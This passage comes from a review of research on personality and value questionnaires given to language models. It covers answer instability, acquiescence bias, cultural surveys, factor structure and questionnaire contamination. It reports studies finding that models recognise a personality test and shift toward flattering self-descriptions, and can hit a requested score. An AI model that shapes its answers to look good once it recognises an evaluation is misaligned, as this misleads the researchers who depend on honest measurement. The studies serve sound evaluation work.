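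√(0.43 × 0.31) ≈ 0.37.

A correlation a little under 0.3 is not far below that ceiling. The ceiling is only approximate, because the researchers paired each PVQ score with donations made after a chat on the same topic, and any effect of the topic on both would raise the correlation. Still, the questionnaire and the donations could both be poor measures of the same thing. Whatever the reason for the low correlation, a single PVQ score predicts donations only weakly.

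### Item order, wording and the model's own answers

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* gave models two personality questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models answered the items one after another in a single conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 orders and set the temperature to 0, so that a model always gave its most probable answer. Differences between runs therefore came mainly from the order, which changed what the model had read and said before each item.

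Order alone changed the answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of answers to the same item was above 0.3 points, which the researchers consider a danger in medicine, education and other sensitive uses. But very different models could have that standard deviation. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3, and few people would call it erratic. A model that answers 4 in 99 runs and 1 in the hundredth has almost the same standard deviation, but it occasionally reverses its answer. The safety argument depends on this second pattern, which a standard deviation can't distinguish from the first.

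Small deviations on single items also partly cancel out when they are averaged into a trait score. If the deviations on a ten-item scale were independent and about 0.3 each, the average would vary by about 0.1. But answers within one conversation are not independent, so the real variation may well be higher.

The researchers suspected that some items confuse models because they describe human experiences. They rewrote these items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the answers varied just as much. They also paraphrased every item in 100 ways. For the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added to the variation that reordering had caused, but it made no significant difference for the 19 smaller models.

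Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, directly tested how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. They gave seven models a 120-item inventory drawn from the IPIP, both with each item in a fresh conversation and with all items in the same one. In each setting, they varied one feature of the test at a time, using three versions of that feature. The table shows, for two of the features, the percentage of items that received the same score in all three versions.

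| | Option order, separate chats | Option order, one chat | Instruction, separate chats | Instruction, one chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.7 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.0 | 90.8 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.7 | 40.8 | 45.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.2 | 43.3 | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 25.8 | 39.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 35.8 | 13.3 | 76.7 |
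| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.2 | 66.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

Agreement was very low when the models answered in separate chats. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave the same score on only 14 of the 120 items when the order of the answer options changed. The comparison covered seven models and five features, including option order, temperature, and the wording of the options and items. Keeping the conversation going raised agreement in 26 of these 35 cases and lowered it in eight.

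The main exception was rewording the instruction, which made both GPT models less consistent in a single conversation than in separate ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, Sandhan and colleagues attribute this to its heavy training on instructions. Another possibility is that a new instruction changes the first few answers, which then influence later answers in the same conversation.

The researchers tested that kind of influence by replacing all the earlier answers with option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B then chose C throughout, while the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times. Much of the consistency within a conversation can therefore come from copying earlier answers, at least in some models.

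Keeping the conversation reduced the noise but also shifted the scores systematically. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each had clearly different Big Five profiles with and without the conversation, and many individual answers moved to the opposite side of the scale. A researcher who looked only at consistency would miss this shift.

One way to judge which of the two profiles is better is to compare them with human ratings. Sandhan and colleagues did this by having GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo play 32 characters from works such as *Harry Potter*, which people had also rated. Keeping the conversation history improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's match with the human ratings from 67.9 to 68.7 on their scale, but random answers scored 67.4, so neither setting did much better than chance. The difference from chance was clearer in the average error, at 6.9 and 6.5 against 8.2 for random answers, but the two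 settings were again close.

The two studies agree more closely on the effect of earlier answers than their summaries suggest. The abstract of *Persistent Instability* says that conversation history can increase variability, but in its results variability rose only for models below 50 billion parameters and fell for larger ones. In Sandhan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B was the only model whose agreement fell more often than it rose.

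### A divorce in the prompt

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) described situations to the models instead of holding conversations with them. Before giving a standard 60-item Big Five test, they told the model that it was in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or that it had been through one of six life events, such as marriage or unemployment. They tested four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that give a model extra instructions and have it work through a task step by step.

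Some of the changes were large. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales that go up to 60. The same model scored 52.5 on extraversion when told to be very extraverted and 20.9 when told to be very introverted, so the drop after the divorce was about a third of that range.

This change is hard to call unwanted, because the prompt instructs the model to take its circumstances into account, and a model that answered as before would not be following it. In effect, the instruction gives the model the role of a recently divorced person, which it exaggerates somewhat. The result doesn't show that the model's answers would change this way if it were talking to a divorced user. Giving the model a location, such as being at work, less clearly assigns it a role, and GPT-4o-mini's answers changed less in that case.

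Yu and colleagues conclude that life events change models much more than they change people, but their figures conflict. One table gives Claude Sonnet 4 a coefficient of 0.07 for divorce, close to the human value of 0.05, but the text describes drops of more than 12 points in that model's conscientiousness and agreeableness after the same event.

The two frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both ran on GPT-4o-mini. The model's conscientiousness score typically fell by around 2 points when it was tested by itself. AutoGen, with its default settings, lost nearly 20 points in several locations, and CAMEL mostly lost 4 to 6. A score published for GPT-4o-mini is therefore a poor guide to how a product built on it would score, because the added instructions can affect the score more than the situation the test was designed to study.

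Presets also changed the size of the shifts. When the researchers set GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism low, its score averaged 13.5 and rose by up to 6.2 points after a divorce. When they set it high, the score averaged 55.1 and fell by 2.7. Yu and colleagues interpret this as personality moderating the response to events. The scale may explain some of the difference, since the lowest possible score is 12 and a character at 13.5 can fall by only 1.5 points.

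### English and Chinese

A change of language is harder to classify, because a developer might want the same character in every language or might want a model to respond in ways that suit local readers. In 2026 *Royal Society Open Science* published a test of five chatbots with the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, researchers in China gave it to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, and also to Le Chat in French, with 30 repetitions for each model and language.

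On a five-point scale, GPT-4o scored 4.74 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.38 in English and 4.81 in Chinese. The order of the two models therefore depends on the language, with GPT-4o scoring higher only in English. A table that ranks chatbots by openness would need to state the language, because the ranking may not hold in another one.

Random variation between runs can't plausibly explain gaps this large. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* measured GPT-4o's openness 20 times with an English BFI and found a standard deviation of 0.25. At that spread, an average of 30 runs would be precise to within about 0.1 points, but GPT-4o's two averages differ by 0.71.

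The shift is systematic, but language may not be its only cause, because all thirty repetitions used the same Chinese translation. Rewording items within English also changes answers. In Sandhan and colleagues' tests with separate chats, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same score to all three versions of an item only 54% of the time. Testing several independent translations of the BFI-2 would show how much of the gap comes from the language and how much from the phrasing. Chinese wording doesn't make every model sound less open, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 moved in opposite directions.

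A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* found a more uniform pattern. According to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026), models gave more relationship-focused and context-aware responses to prompts in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical ones to prompts in English. Cultural psychologists would predict a difference in this direction, so it looks less like an accident of phrasing.

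### Playing a nationality

Masoud and colleagues' VSM study tested whether the models' scores ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries in the published order. All the models struggled with this, though GPT-4 adapted fairly well to China. The test requires scores to differ between contexts, so a model that gave the same answers for every country would fail.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were very similar, falling near the middle of nearly all six cultural dimensions and far from the human scores. A model that gives every country a middling score will seem well aligned with any country that happens to be in the middle. The researchers therefore considered both the distance from the human score and how far the model's answers for a country departed from its global average. Using the country's own language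 usually helped.

This resembles how the Tolkien characters became alike in long chats. In both cases the roles differ less than they should, so the questionnaire has little real difference to detect.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether the remaining differences mean much. They tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values:

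- *stability*: the result belongs to the model and not to the design of the test
- *extrapolability*: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others
- *steerability*: prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture

Models' answers changed with the format of the questions. A model's agreement with a culture on some dimensions poorly predicted its agreement on others, and models behaved erratically when told to represent a culture.

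More repetitions, or averaging over many formats, would make scores more stable but wouldn't fix the failure of extrapolability, because we still couldn't infer anything about power distance from a match on individualism. In the study by Masoud and colleagues, a correct ranking of three countries on one dimension is therefore weak evidence that a model represents those cultures. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so random guessing would get any one dimension right a sixth of the time.

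### Are larger or newer models steadier?

Larger models tend to vary less, though the trend is uneven. *Persistent Instability* found that larger models gave less varied answers to the same item and described themselves in more flattering terms, with some trait scores outside the usual human range. Scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary, so part of the apparent stability may be a ceiling effect, as the researchers acknowledge.

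In *Stick to your Role!*, larger Qwen models were more stable, but they had also been trained on more text. The LLaMA 2 models mostly had low stability at every size from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Sandhan and colleagues' results for Llama are also mixed. When they reworded the answer options within one conversation, the 70-billion-parameter model gave the same scores on 83% of items and the 405-billion-parameter model on 37%.

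There is less evidence about newer models, and it doesn't show steady improvement. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 was slightly but consistently less stable than the November 2023 version. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* describes a retest of seven models that found Llama 3 and GPT-4o more consistent over time than GPT-4 and Gemini. In the 20 repeated BFI measurements from *Effects of personality steering*, the standard deviation averaged 0.14 across the five traits for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for GPT-5. Those runs repeated the same test, so they measure random variation and don't show how the three models respond to a new context.

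Leading models now usually write out some reasoning before they answer, which may make their scores less stable. *Persistent Instability* tested this on GPT-OSS, Qwen 3, DeepSeek and two Claude models from 2025. Answers to the same item generally varied more with reasoning than without, and in GPT-OSS they varied more as the reasoning effort increased. Yet with reasoning, the probabilities in the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models mostly showed greater confidence in each individual answer. In the researchers' view, a model arrives at different justifications in different runs and then answers in line with the one it has written.

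## Do the scores reflect traits or habits of answering?

Even perfectly steady scores may come from a habit of answering, such as leaning towards "agree", and would then depend on how the items were worded. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) made the most thorough case that models' answers do follow traits. The study covered 18 models by the time *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

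### The case for personality tests

Reliability statistics require variation, so the researchers changed the text around the items. In each prompt, they told the model to answer in a way that matched a short biography, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. They used 50 biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 combinations. Each combination was the equivalent of one participant in a human study.

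Under every combination, the model took a 300-item IPIP inventory (the IPIP-NEO-300), the 44-item BFI and 11 shorter tests of related matters such as mood, aggression and creativity. It saw one item at a time, and the researchers took the most probable answer. They then checked four things:

- *reliability*, using Cronbach's alpha and two similar statistics
- *convergent validity*: whether a trait's IPIP score correlates with the BFI score for the same trait
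- *discriminant validity*: whether that correlation exceeds the correlations with the other four traits by at least 0.40 on average
- *criterion validity*: whether the scores relate to the 11 other tests as they do in people, so that agreeable "participants" are less aggressive, for instance

The table shows the second and third checks for eight of the models. The last column is the average correlation between different traits, ignoring sign, and equals the first column minus the margin.

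| | Same trait on both tests | Margin over other traits | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

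All six base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, failed. The alphas of PaLM 62B, a Google model, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Those of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM 62B, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones. Five of the 18 models reached the margin of 0.40: GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and the three larger Flan-PaLM models.

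The last column is less encouraging, because in GPT-3.5 Turbo a score on one trait correlated at 0.56 on average with scores on traits it should have little to do with. This may be because some prompts made the model describe itself more favourably on everything, so that it scored as kinder, tidier and calmer. This would also help it pass the criterion check, because a model that describes itself favourably would rate itself as creative and not aggressive. Serapio-García and colleagues counted correlations stronger than the human ones as a success, so the check could not detect this tendency.

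### Giving a model a personality

The researchers next tried to set the models' traits by describing a character using 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "silent". Qualifiers like "a bit" and "extremely" gave nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score changed by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, while Mistral 7B Instruct's changed by only 0.78.

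Four of the models also wrote social media updates in these roles, and a separate program estimated personality from the text. Flan-PaLM 540B's updates often contained words like "happy" and "relaxing" when it played characters with extremely low neuroticism, and words like "hate" and "depressed" when the characters' neuroticism was extremely high. The questionnaire scores correlated with the program's estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

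This is good evidence that a capable model can play a personality consistently across two tasks. But the same adjectives shaped both the questionnaire answers and the updates, whereas people don't get such a list before they post online. The characters also ranged from one extreme to the other, which raises the correlation. The result therefore doesn't show that, without a persona, a model's score predicts how it writes.

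According to the published abstract, the measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations". St John's College, Cambridge, went further in its article *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, announcing the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. In the same article, Serapio-García warned that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in a task.

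### Separating a trait from a bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested models without personas and reached a much more negative conclusion. Their argument starts from a simple equation for the answer to one item:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's level on the trait. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is the same for every item, and ε is everything specific to an individual item.

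Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before anyone flips the reverse-keyed answers. If the ε's average out, then

F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b.

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. Solving for each gives two estimates:

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

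A respondent whose answers average 4 on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, on a five-point scale where the midpoint m is 3, agrees about equally with "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The trait estimate is 3 + (4 − 4) / 2 = 3, the midpoint, and the bias is (4 + 4) / 2 − 3 = +1. The same respondent would score 4 and look rather neurotic on a test with only forward-keyed items, but would look calm on a test with only reverse-keyed items, where the scorer flips the 4 to a 2.

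How much the bias distorts an ordinary score depends on the share of reverse-keyed items, p. After flipping, the expected score is

θ + (1 − 2p)b.

The distortion disappears when half the items are reverse-keyed. The IPIP-NEO-300 comes close, with 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items for neuroticism. That makes p 0.45, so even a bias of a full point would raise the neuroticism score by only 0.1.

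On the PVQ, where p is 0, the full bias enters each of the ten scores unless the researcher applies Schwartz's correction, which subtracts the respondent's average answer. The correction can't restore differences the bias has already erased, as when a model gives every item the top rating.

### What separates one model from another

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 instruction-tuned models, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok from spring 2026. Each model counted as one respondent.

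They then asked whether respondents differ from each other mainly in trait or in bias, which the correlation between F and R can reveal. Write T for the variance of the trait across respondents and B for the variance of the bias. If trait and bias are independent, F and R both have variance T + B, and their covariance is B − T. Their correlation is then

ρ = (B − T) / (B + T).

Adding 1 to both sides gives 1 + ρ = 2B / (B + T), so the share of the variance that comes from bias is

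B / (B + T) = (1 + ρ) / 2.

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people, as those who agreed that they worry tended to disagree that they keep their cool. This gives a bias share of (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9%. In the models, ρ was +0.68, which gives a bias share of (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84%. Models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with its opposite. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people.

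Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item, but they don't explain this result. Without them, the correlations still ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, which corresponds to bias shares of roughly 78% to 87%.

The second part of the study added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, which 1,507 people had also taken. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. In a task, the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others, so that a respondent who just prefers the letter B is not scored as risk-seeking.

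Across all 29 measures, how consistent the models appeared depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items. That share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would take as a sign of an excellent scale. With balanced keying, consistency fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52.

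The equation predicts this pattern when the respondents differ only in bias. Two items with the same keying then have a positive correlation c, and two items with opposite keying have a correlation of −c after flipping. With many items, the average over all pairs is about

c(1 − 2p)².

A tendency to choose high numbers raises the score by its full amount when every item is forward-keyed, but cancels out when half are reverse-keyed. A high alpha on an all-forward questionnaire can therefore occur even if the models differ only in how readily they choose high numbers.

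The pattern held when Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model saw earlier items, how they extracted the answers and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten combinations. Models often mishandle negation, but removing the negated reverse-keyed items from the IPIP-NEO-300 hardly changed its results.

The bias skewed some models towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Earlier research had hinted at this. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first study to look for a human-like tendency to agree found that models were sensitive to changes in the prompt, but in no consistent pattern. Meyer and colleagues doubt that a uniform habit of pleasing the user explains the bias, because such a habit would push all models the same way.

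### Could the models simply have similar traits?

The bias share compares two variances, so it can be high because the models' biases differ a lot or because their traits differ very little. Suppose the trait has a standard deviation of 0.7 points among people and the bias one of 0.25. The bias share is then

0.25² / (0.7² + 0.25²) ≈ 11%.

Now take a group of models with exactly the same spread of bias, whose developers have all trained them to be similarly kind, careful and calm. If the trait has a standard deviation of only 0.1 among them, the bias share is

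0.25² / (0.1² + 0.25²) ≈ 86%.

Both invented cases fall within the ranges that Meyer and colleagues report, yet the models in the second case all have clear and nearly identical personalities.

The correlation of −0.95 doesn't settle whether the scores reflect traits or habits of answering, because correlations between items across models also depend on how much the models differ. If the models have similar traits, alpha will be low on a balanced test, however strong those traits are. Psychologists know this problem from human samples. A test of extraversion would look unreliable if only very outgoing people took it.

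If the models shared a kind and careful character, each model's trait estimates should be high for agreeableness and conscientiousness and low for neuroticism. Instead, the estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. The open models' biases were also large in absolute terms. For the panel as a whole, these results are evidence against the models having strong but similar traits. However, the panel consisted mostly of small open models, and the median size of the open models was 7.5 billion parameters.

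The alternative is still plausible for the proprietary models. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large as the median person's on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages were still positively correlated, though less strongly than in the open models. When the biases are of roughly human size, a positive correlation suggests that the traits vary little between models. With only ten proprietary models, Meyer and colleagues could not draw separate conclusions about them.

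The BFI scores in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* show what such similarity might look like. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 averaged 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 for agreeableness, while the human average was 3.66, with a standard deviation of 0.72. A tendency to agree can't explain these scores, because four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-keyed, so a bias of a full point on every answer would add only 0.11. For neuroticism, the three models scored between 1.96 and 2.11, about a point below the human average. Comparing the three on agreeableness would find almost no trait variance, although all of them are far from the scale's midpoint.

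These three models are from one company, but *AI Psychometrics*, an earlier study using the BFI, also found a resemblance, describing the profiles of its six English-language models as "surprisingly homogeneous".

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles are "artifacts of the instrument used to measure them". Their data support the narrower claim that questionnaire scores reveal little about how models differ in personality. The data also suggest that small open models have hardly any trait to measure. They don't show this for leading models, although the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 did change noticeably between using only forward-keyed items and only reverse-keyed ones.

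A model's response bias is fairly stable. It kept its direction and size within a questionnaire, but carried over less well from questionnaires to tasks. For example, a model that favours high ratings on a questionnaire may not favour the second option in a lottery task.

### What this means for the 2025 study

Meyer and colleagues list the reliability figures of Serapio-García and colleagues among those that need re-evaluation. But both studies used the IPIP-NEO-300, which has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. On a test balanced this way, bias can't produce alphas as high as Flan-PaLM's, which were in the 0.90s. For each trait, some of the 1,250 prompts must have made the model agree more with forward-keyed items and less with reverse-keyed ones.

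It is less clear how much of the variation this accounts for. With 60 items per trait, alpha reaches 0.95 when the average correlation between items is only 0.24, so a sizeable bias could also be present. Publishing the correlation between forward and reverse averages across the 1,250 prompts would show how large the bias was.

The two studies also measured different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model's answers under many biographies, while Meyer and colleagues compared many models without biographies. A model's ability to play many characters coherently is little evidence of its default character, which may be weak or much like that of other models.

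*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) shows how much alpha depends on the source of variation in the answers. When models played personas, their average alphas on the BFI were between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as in people. When the researchers varied the models' settings instead, GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same answers each time, and its alphas were about zero.

The evidence is therefore still consistent with the claim that a questionnaire can measure the personality a capable model has been told to play. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 results support ranking models by their default agreeableness.

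### Do the answers form five traits?

The items of a Big Five inventory should fall into five groups. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) looked for these groups in the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat.

They first measured the tendency to agree, using a 50-item IPIP test that just over a million people had taken online. Their index is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items, which in the notation above is (θ + b) − (θ − b) = 2b. The human average was near zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored about 1.5. GPT-4's score means a bias (b) of 0.3 points and was higher than that of 89% of the people.

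The researchers then had the models answer the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 personas, taken from an earlier version of the Serapio-García study. None of the models produced the five groups. GPT-4 only partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and the other two didn't. Yet the alphas looked good, about 0.9 for GPT-4 and 0.7 for GPT-3.5. Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha is meaningless as a measure of reliability when the assumed structure doesn't fit the data.

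The contrast with people is less sharp in some of their other results. A statistical model with one factor per trait fit GPT-4 and people about equally poorly, scoring 0.78 and 0.79 on an index where 0.95 is acceptable. When they split each trait into three narrower parts, as the questionnaire's designers intended, the fit improved to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

Sühr and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results were worse than those for Google's PaLM models. The 300-item inventory used with PaLM may work better than the 60-item one, since longer tests tend to be more reliable, or PaLM may have been better at imitating a range of people. Either way, validating one test on one model doesn't show that a different test, or the same test on a different model, is valid.

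In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 244 models from 49 families. They first rated whether the items of five Big Five inventories make sense for a language model. The original items fell short, but versions adapted for models were good enough. Even so, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits correlated so strongly (at least 0.92) that they formed a single trait.

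A correlation of 0.92 means that two supposedly separate traits share about 85% of their variance, so a benchmark that reports both is mostly measuring the same thing twice. The merged factor could be a general tendency to give favourable answers or, if the inventory has few reverse-keyed items, to agree. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found some support for the first explanation, because instruction tuning had shifted the scores towards socially desirable traits. Such training could also make models from different companies resemble each other, which fits the small variance between them.

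Models may well differ in ways that the Big Five inventories don't cover. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 240 items written for language models and found five factors, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. The same factors appeared when the researchers split the data in half, and agreement between repeated runs was 0.965 or higher. None of the factors correlated reliably with a Big Five trait.

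But those results depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers measured the same characteristics with direct statements and with short scenarios, the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model that scored as guarded on the direct statements was no more likely than others to choose the guarded response in a scenario.

*Machine individuality* (2026) had models rate words on 14 scales, such as how moral or how pleasant they are, instead of asking the models about themselves. After removing what all the models agreed on and each model's general preference for high or low ratings, the study found that models' distinctive ratings of particular words still explained 4.8% to 34.0% of the variance, depending on the scale. This is evidence that models differ in more than their use of the scale, but distinctive ratings of certain words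 are not enough to establish a personality trait.

### Favourable answers

Reverse-keyed items reveal a habit of agreeing, but not a habit of giving the answer that sounds best. A model that picks the answers that make it look calm will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. The equation above counts such answers towards the trait, not the bias. Part of the 10–19% that Meyer and colleagues attribute to trait may therefore be social desirability.

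Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a way to make this habit visible. They gave models a 100-item IPIP questionnaire in batches, each in a new conversation, and varied how many items a batch contained. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

| | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
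|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the direction that people tend to admire, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. These figures are relative to the spread between people, so they aren't inflated the way comparisons based on repeated runs of one model are. When given ten items at a time instead of one, Llama 3 moved by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

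Salecha and colleagues believe that the models recognise a personality test and give answers that make them look good. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. The most convincing evidence comes from a version with one item per conversation. When the prompt stated that the item came from a Big Five survey, GPT-4's answers shifted about as much as they did when five items appeared together. The model had no earlier answers to match, so a tendency towards consistency can't explain the shift.

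The comparison between models supports the explanation less well. GPT-3.5 recognised the survey only 45% of the time but shifted by 0.48 standard deviations, more than Claude 3 Haiku's 0.29. Recognition may be needed for a large shift, but it doesn't determine how large the shift is.

A tendency to agree accounts for some of the effect. GPT-4's average change was 0.76 points when all items were forward-keyed and 0.37 when all were reverse-keyed. Averaging the two cancels any constant tendency to agree and leaves about 0.57 points, or 0.85 human standard deviations. This suggests that most of the shift was towards favourable answers rather than agreement, assuming the model understood the reversed items, which contained negations.

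These results also suggest a different reading of the midpoint scores that Meyer and colleagues reported. They too presented one item at a time, and GPT-4 scored within 0.64 points of the midpoint on every trait. When shown twenty items at once, it looked open, conscientious and calm. Whether a model appears to have a marked personality can therefore depend on whether it sees enough of the test to recognise it, and neither set of scores is obviously the true one.

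*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses a method from research on faking in job applications. Nine models played 50 personas with known Big Five profiles, answering once honestly and once to make the best impression. On ordinary rating scales, trying to impress moved the scores strongly towards the desirable end.

The researchers then grouped the same 60 statements into 30 pairs, and the model had to choose which statement in each pair fitted better. The paired statements described different traits but were almost equally flattering, differing by at most 0.18 on a nine-point desirability scale. The model could therefore no longer make itself look better by agreeing with every flattering statement. The shift became much smaller, and the scores still mostly recovered the intended profiles.

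This experiment measures how far a model can fake its answers to a questionnaire when told to, not how much it embellishes unprompted. The effect sizes may also be inflated, like Cohen's d in the text-format experiment, because they divide the average shift by how much the shifts vary between personas. The comparison between the two formats is more useful because it shows that the choice of format can remove much of the opportunity to fake.

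### Questionnaires in the training data

Models can recognise these tests partly because the items and scoring keys are widely available online. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' familiarity with four questionnaires: the BFI, the 40-item PVQ, a test of moral views and a test of dark traits. The models were asked to recite items, fill in a missing keyword, name the trait each item measures, convert answers into scores and choose the answer that would produce a given score.

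| | Missing keyword supplied | Error in converting answers to scores | Error in reaching a target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42% | 1.67 | 0.76 |
| Average of 21 models | 41% | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The errors are average distances in scale points. GPT-5 could produce almost exactly the score it was asked for, including on reverse-keyed items. The models also almost always named the trait an item measures correctly. The PVQ and the BFI, two of the questionnaires researchers use most often on models, showed the strongest signs of contamination.

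Some of this comes from understanding the items rather than remembering them. Anyone who understands English can tell that "is talkative" concerns extraversion, and can work out which answer would make a person look extraverted. The models recalled the exact wording poorly, although some refused to recite items because of copyright, which made their recall look worse than it was. To separate memory from understanding, Han and colleagues would have needed a control set of items that could not have been in the training data.

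Salecha and colleagues found a similar shift towards favourable answers after paraphrasing their items, which would not happen if models were only reciting remembered answers. A model that understands what a question is meant to measure can give equally flattering answers to a new questionnaire, so keeping the items secret would give only limited protection.

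## Do questionnaire scores predict what a model writes and does?

A questionnaire score that is flattering and partly memorised could still be useful if it predicted what the model goes on to do. Studies that test this make different comparisons. Some check whether the values a model puts first on a questionnaire also come first in its writing. Others check whether the models that score highest on a trait show the most of it in their behaviour, or change one model's settings and see whether its answers and behaviour change together. As with stability, which comparison matters depends on the claim.

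### Replies to everyday questions

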